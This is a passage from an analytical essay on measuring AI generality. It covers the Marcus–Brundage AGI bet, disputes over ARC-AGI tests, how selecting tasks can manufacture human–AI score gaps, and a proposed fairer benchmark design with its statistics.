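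Those requirements come from a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, published ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary wager, this is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%.

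The two men say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The groups below follow the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
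| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did everything in the first two rows would score six points, and Brundage would still lose. He needs at least two of the last four tasks, which hardly any human could do. Forrester complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that complaint is fair when the question is whether AI generalises as well as people. The video game task is the most relevant to that question. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for Brundage there, although those games are tiny and the bet covers "almost any" game.

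The terms also allow some preparation for each task. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and they rule out using ten completely separate systems. Ten weeks of an engineer's time could make a system much better at one task, and a person learning a new game gets no such help. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the outcome doesn't depend on advances in hardware.

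They later made the proof task more precise, suggesting that a system should have to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all correctly. A system that converted 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. A panel of judges makes the final decision on each task and may take months, so the result could come well into 2028.

The bet is still more useful than most public claims about AGI because it has a date, judges and stakes. Marcus (2022) had complained in *Fortune* that Elon Musk never replied to an earlier offer of a $500,000 bet.

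### Have the goalposts moved?

Critics accuse test designers of changing what a test means once a model passes it, and they can point to the first ARC test. In 2019 Chollet argued that his puzzles could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons of general intelligence between AI systems and people. At its launch in June 2024, ARC Prize said that a solution would, at a minimum, open up "a completely new programming paradigm" in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. OpenAI's o3 got its breakthrough score that December. Seventeen days later, in a post that Willison reproduces, Chollet called the test the simplest possible assessment of fluid intelligence and played down what passing it means.

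The claim from 2024 has not held up, because the reasoning models that mastered the first test scored in single digits on the second, far from perfect and reliable generalisation. The claim from 2019 is harder to judge. A test can measure fluid intelligence over a narrow range, but it can't support a fair comparison with people once scores reach the top of that range. Chollet could answer that his paper made fairness depend on similar prior knowledge, a condition that language models trained on much of the web never met.

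Chollet's reply is that the puzzles were a minimum. Failing them shows that a system has almost no ability to adapt, while passing them shows that it has some fluid intelligence. ARC Prize (2025) credits the first test with identifying the moment in late 2024 when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". Case and Danger make a similar point by comparing the first test with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners in machine vision use to try out their programs. On this view, Chollet's definition of AGI hasn't changed, and the tests are successive steps towards it. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't excuse the 2024 announcement, which promised much more from the first test than it delivered.

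Even the modest claim of 2025 may be too strong. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. By Cognizant's own count, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where people averaged 64% in one earlier study. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it on altered copies of the examples. Few people would say this network has more fluid intelligence than the average person. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 may therefore show mainly that somebody found a good way to represent the puzzles.

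The foundation stated its position on ARC-AGI-3 before any model did well on it. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." He added that while it remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI did not exist. The foundation's public message was less consistent. When the test came out, Semafor reported that the foundation was presenting it as a way to warn people when AGI arrives. Donkers personally thought that only a completely new paradigm would saturate the games, and that no big laboratory would do it with money and computing power. A big laboratory saturated them within months, but outsiders know too little about Astra's design to say whether it counts as a new paradigm.

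In the same article, Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, says that ARC Prize makes a falsifiable claim that there is no AGI because people can do these problems and AI cannot. Astra has falsified the premise for ARC-AGI-3, at least with its memory features switched on. The conclusion has therefore lost its support, though it could still be true for some other reason. Knoop's statement that "we lack evidence to call this AGI" is accordingly weaker than Kamradt's. Until ARC-AGI-4 comes out, the best evidence that ordinary people can still do things the top models can't comes from other groups' tests, such as those about everyday photographs.

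ARC Prize could answer much of the charge that it moves the goalposts by stating in advance when it would stop looking for gaps between human and AI abilities. "When we run out of gaps" sets no threshold. A usable rule would specify how many designers must search, for how long, and how few suitable tasks they must find for the search to end.

### How selection creates a gap

Test designers can find tasks that people solve and AI does not, even when neither is better overall. Suppose they write 1,000 tasks, people and a model each solve 80% of them, and the model is as likely to fail a task that people solve as one that people fail. About 160 of the tasks will then be ones that people solve and the model does not.

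| | Model solves | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People solve | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| People fail | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The designers now throw away every task that the model solved. People solve 160 of the 200 that remain, so on the published test people score 80% and the model scores 0%. If the designers also discard the 40 tasks that people failed, the scores become 100% and 0%. Someone who favoured the model could instead keep only the tasks from the original set that people failed, and publish a test on which the model scores 80% and people score 0%.

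These scores are accurate. People solve 160 tasks that the model doesn't, which is enough to show a gap under the test-maker's criterion. But two equally able people who slip up on different tasks would each show a gap relative to the other, and nobody would say that each generalises worse than the other. Read literally, the criterion requires more than equality, because the model must never fail where ordinary people succeed.

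Test designers openly select tasks in this way. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Kamradt explained that the foundation focuses on tasks that are relatively easy for people but "hard, or impossible, for AI" (quoted in Willison (2025)). Case and Danger note that ARC-AGI-2's designers removed every puzzle that a brute-force program could solve. This makes sense for a foundation that wants to show researchers what to work on, but it becomes a problem when readers treat the difference between human and AI scores as the size of the gap in generalisation.

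The rules in *ARC-AGI-3* don't mention dropping a game because a leading model solved it, but they do select games that people can solve. That alone can create a score gap between people and a model that are equally capable. If the designers in the example had kept only the 800 tasks that people solved, people would score 100% and the model 80%.

ARC-AGI-3 accepts a game if at least two of ten people finish it, which is a low bar. Imagine a game that each person has only a 20% chance of finishing. The chance that at least two out of ten succeed is

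$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

so more than half of such games would get in. The foundation would count each one as solvable by humans, while a model that was exactly as good as the average player would finish a fifth of them.

Giving the model a second try can show whether its failures were bad luck. If it had an 80% chance on every task, it would solve about 160 of its 200 failures on a fresh attempt. If it failed nearly all of them again, something about those tasks must be difficult for it. Designers could then write new tasks of the same kind and see whether people still do better on them. If people do, the designers have found a real weakness, though they still don't know how common it is.

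To measure how common such weaknesses are, test designers have to choose tasks without regard to which ones models fail. They could commission puzzles from people who have never seen a model's results, or choose at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the most popular games in an app store. Arkoudas and Batzoglou follow a related rule in ProofGrid, their test of logical proofs. They don't make tasks harder through tricks, obscure rules or the quirks of particular models. This excludes unfair tasks, but ProofGrid also includes challenge tasks that no current model solves. These are useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for estimating the gap between models and people.

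### A design that both sides could accept

No existing test meets all the conditions that the disputes over ARC-AGI-3 suggest. A test that did might use 300 tasks, a number chosen for convenience, and work as follows.

1. Ten teams each write 30 tasks, as unlike one another as they can make them. The teams do not work for AI developers, do not see one another's tasks and do not try them on any model. ARC Prize has gone part of the way, with a panel of academics that audits its testing. But ARC Prize also announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Sponsors need not influence a test, but one that is meant to settle an argument shouldn't rely on money from companies whose models it will judge.

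2. Before anyone plays, the teams hand the tasks and the scoring rules to an outside body that keeps them secret. The foundation changed its human baseline three weeks after launch. It had good reasons and the effect on scores was small, but the same change made after Astra's result would have looked like an attempt to alter the verdict.

3. Ten members of the public try each task. They get the same instructions as the model, have never seen the format, and earn more for whatever the scoring rewards, so that if moves count, saving moves pays. Teams that need to check whether a task is possible use a separate group of people, because otherwise the screening raises the human score.

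4. People and models face the same stated limits on actions, time and money. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, people had to stop after 30 minutes, while the foundation stopped models after a set number of moves. TBPN Digest also mentions a cap of $10,000 on each official run, yet all the runs that ARC Prize published for Astra cost more than $17,000. The cap must have changed or not applied to them.

5. Every model uses one harness, which the organisers choose before the tasks exist and nobody adjusts afterwards. It includes ordinary memory features. Kamradt's dividing line is a sensible one here. He accepts whatever a developer builds into a product that it sells to everyone, and rejects instructions that somebody wrote to help a model play these particular games. If models may run programs or keep notes, people get a computer and paper.

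6. The organisers publish the results for each task, with the number of people who solved it and the number of the model's attempts that succeeded. An average would hide the difference between a model that is slightly worse at everything and one that is hopeless at a few kinds of task.

The cost would be manageable. Having ten people try each of 300 tasks would take 3,000 attempts, close to the 2,893 in the ARC-AGI-3 study. At that study's base fee of $12.78 per attempt, paying people would cost about $38,000 before bonuses. Running a model once on each task would cost about $103,000 at the per-task cost of Astra's best run. Writing the tasks would probably be the largest expense. ARC Prize had to hire eleven game developers, and it tested 414 candidate games to end up with 135.

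The organisers would also have to define a gap task before they started. Suppose they define it as one that at least six of the ten people solve and that the model fails three times in a row. A model with an 80% chance of success at every attempt would still, by chance, fail three in a row on 0.8% of the tasks, or two or three out of 300.

As a check, three more people try each task, and the organisers treat their attempts as if they were the model's three. If this control group also produces two or three gap tasks, the same number from a model is no sign of a gap.

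### What finding nothing would prove

Suppose the organisers find no gap tasks. If such tasks make up a share $r$ of everything the teams might have written, the chance of drawing none in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-r)^n$. With 300 tasks and a share of 1%, that chance is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. If the share were 1% or more, the organisers would therefore find no gap tasks less than 5% of the time, so they could say with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%.

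| Independent tasks without a gap | Upper limit on the share of gap tasks (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 hidden games. Even with a perfect record on those, Astra might still fail about one in twenty similar games that most people could finish.

This calculation assumes that the 300 tasks are independent. If each team wrote thirty variations on one idea, a model that understood the idea would probably solve them all, and the 300 tasks would provide little more evidence than ten. The organisers could then conclude only that fewer than about a quarter of such ideas contain a gap. Under this design, each team therefore writes tasks that differ as much as possible.

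A clean result also covers only the kinds of task that the teams were likely to write. Three hundred puzzles on a screen would not show whether a model could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or learn an office job. Astra, for example, came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games but correctly answered little more than half of the questions about everyday photographs and videos.

Even after a clean result, a determined test-maker could still build a benchmark that shows a gap. If the model fails 1% of tasks that people solve, a foundation that wrote 10,000 such tasks could expect to find about 100 failures. Those would be enough for a new benchmark on which people score near 100% and the model scores zero. The benchmark would correctly show that a gap exists, but for most purposes it is more useful to know that the gap affects at most one task in a hundred.

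If the test found gap tasks, a sample of 300 tasks would be enough for a rough estimate of how common they are. If 30 of the 300 were gap tasks, the estimated range for the true share would be about 7% to 14%. The organisers should then count the opposite cases, in which the model succeeds and most people fail. If there were 30 of those too, people and the model would have different strengths, and it would be misleading to call either the better generaliser.

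### Signs that each kind of gap has closed

This kind of test shows most directly whether the test-maker's criterion has been met, and it can also check efficiency by recording how many moves or examples are used. Each of the four meanings of "closed" needs different evidence.

| Reading | What we would see if the gap had closed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Score parity | A model matches the stated human score on a named test, under the published rules | A recount or a fairer human sample puts people ahead, or the test tasks turn out to have been in the training data |
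| Efficiency parity | On new tasks of many kinds, the model reaches a set level of skill with no more examples or actions than people need | On one whole kind of new task, the model repeatedly needs several times as much experience as people do |
| Test-maker's criterion | Independent teams search hard, under a stopping rule they announced beforehand, and find no such tasks | One task that most ordinary people solve and the model keeps failing, with new versions giving the same result |
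| Open-ended learning | Over months in the same job, a model improves as much as new employees do without retraining by its developer | People keep getting better after the model has levelled off |

As developers train models on tasks similar to those in a test, matching human scores on that test becomes weaker evidence that models can handle new tasks as well as people do.

To test for efficiency parity, the organisers would have to plot skill against experience for people and for the model on the same task, rather than compare a single total, since both can reach the same final skill after improving at very different rates along the way. They would also have to vary the length of the tasks, because a model that keeps pace with people for the first hundred moves of a game may fall behind over ten thousand, when the early moves no longer fit in its memory.

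Under the test-maker's criterion, one good counterexample outweighs any number of passed tests. The counterexample has to be repeatable, because any person or model will fail some tasks by accident if given enough of them. It should also hold up when the format changes. If a model fails a puzzle drawn as a picture but solves the same puzzle written as text, the designers have found a problem in how it processes images rather than in how it generalises.

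Learning over months is the hardest to test, and nobody in the dispute over Astra has proposed a trial of it. An insurer could start 30 new employees and 30 copies of a model on the same day, give them the same manual and similar claims, and have assessors grade a sample of their decisions each week without knowing who made them. Each copy could keep notes, but its developer could not retrain it during the trial. The copies should work separately, at least at first, because people can't merge their memories and the trial is meant to measure how well a single learner learns.

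The model tested in such a trial would probably be outdated by the end. Only about two months separated GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from Astra's, and several new models would be released during a six-month trial. The result would still be hard to explain away. If the people made half as many mistakes in the sixth month as in the first, while the model made just as many, the model would not have learned the job as they had, even if it started out ahead of them.
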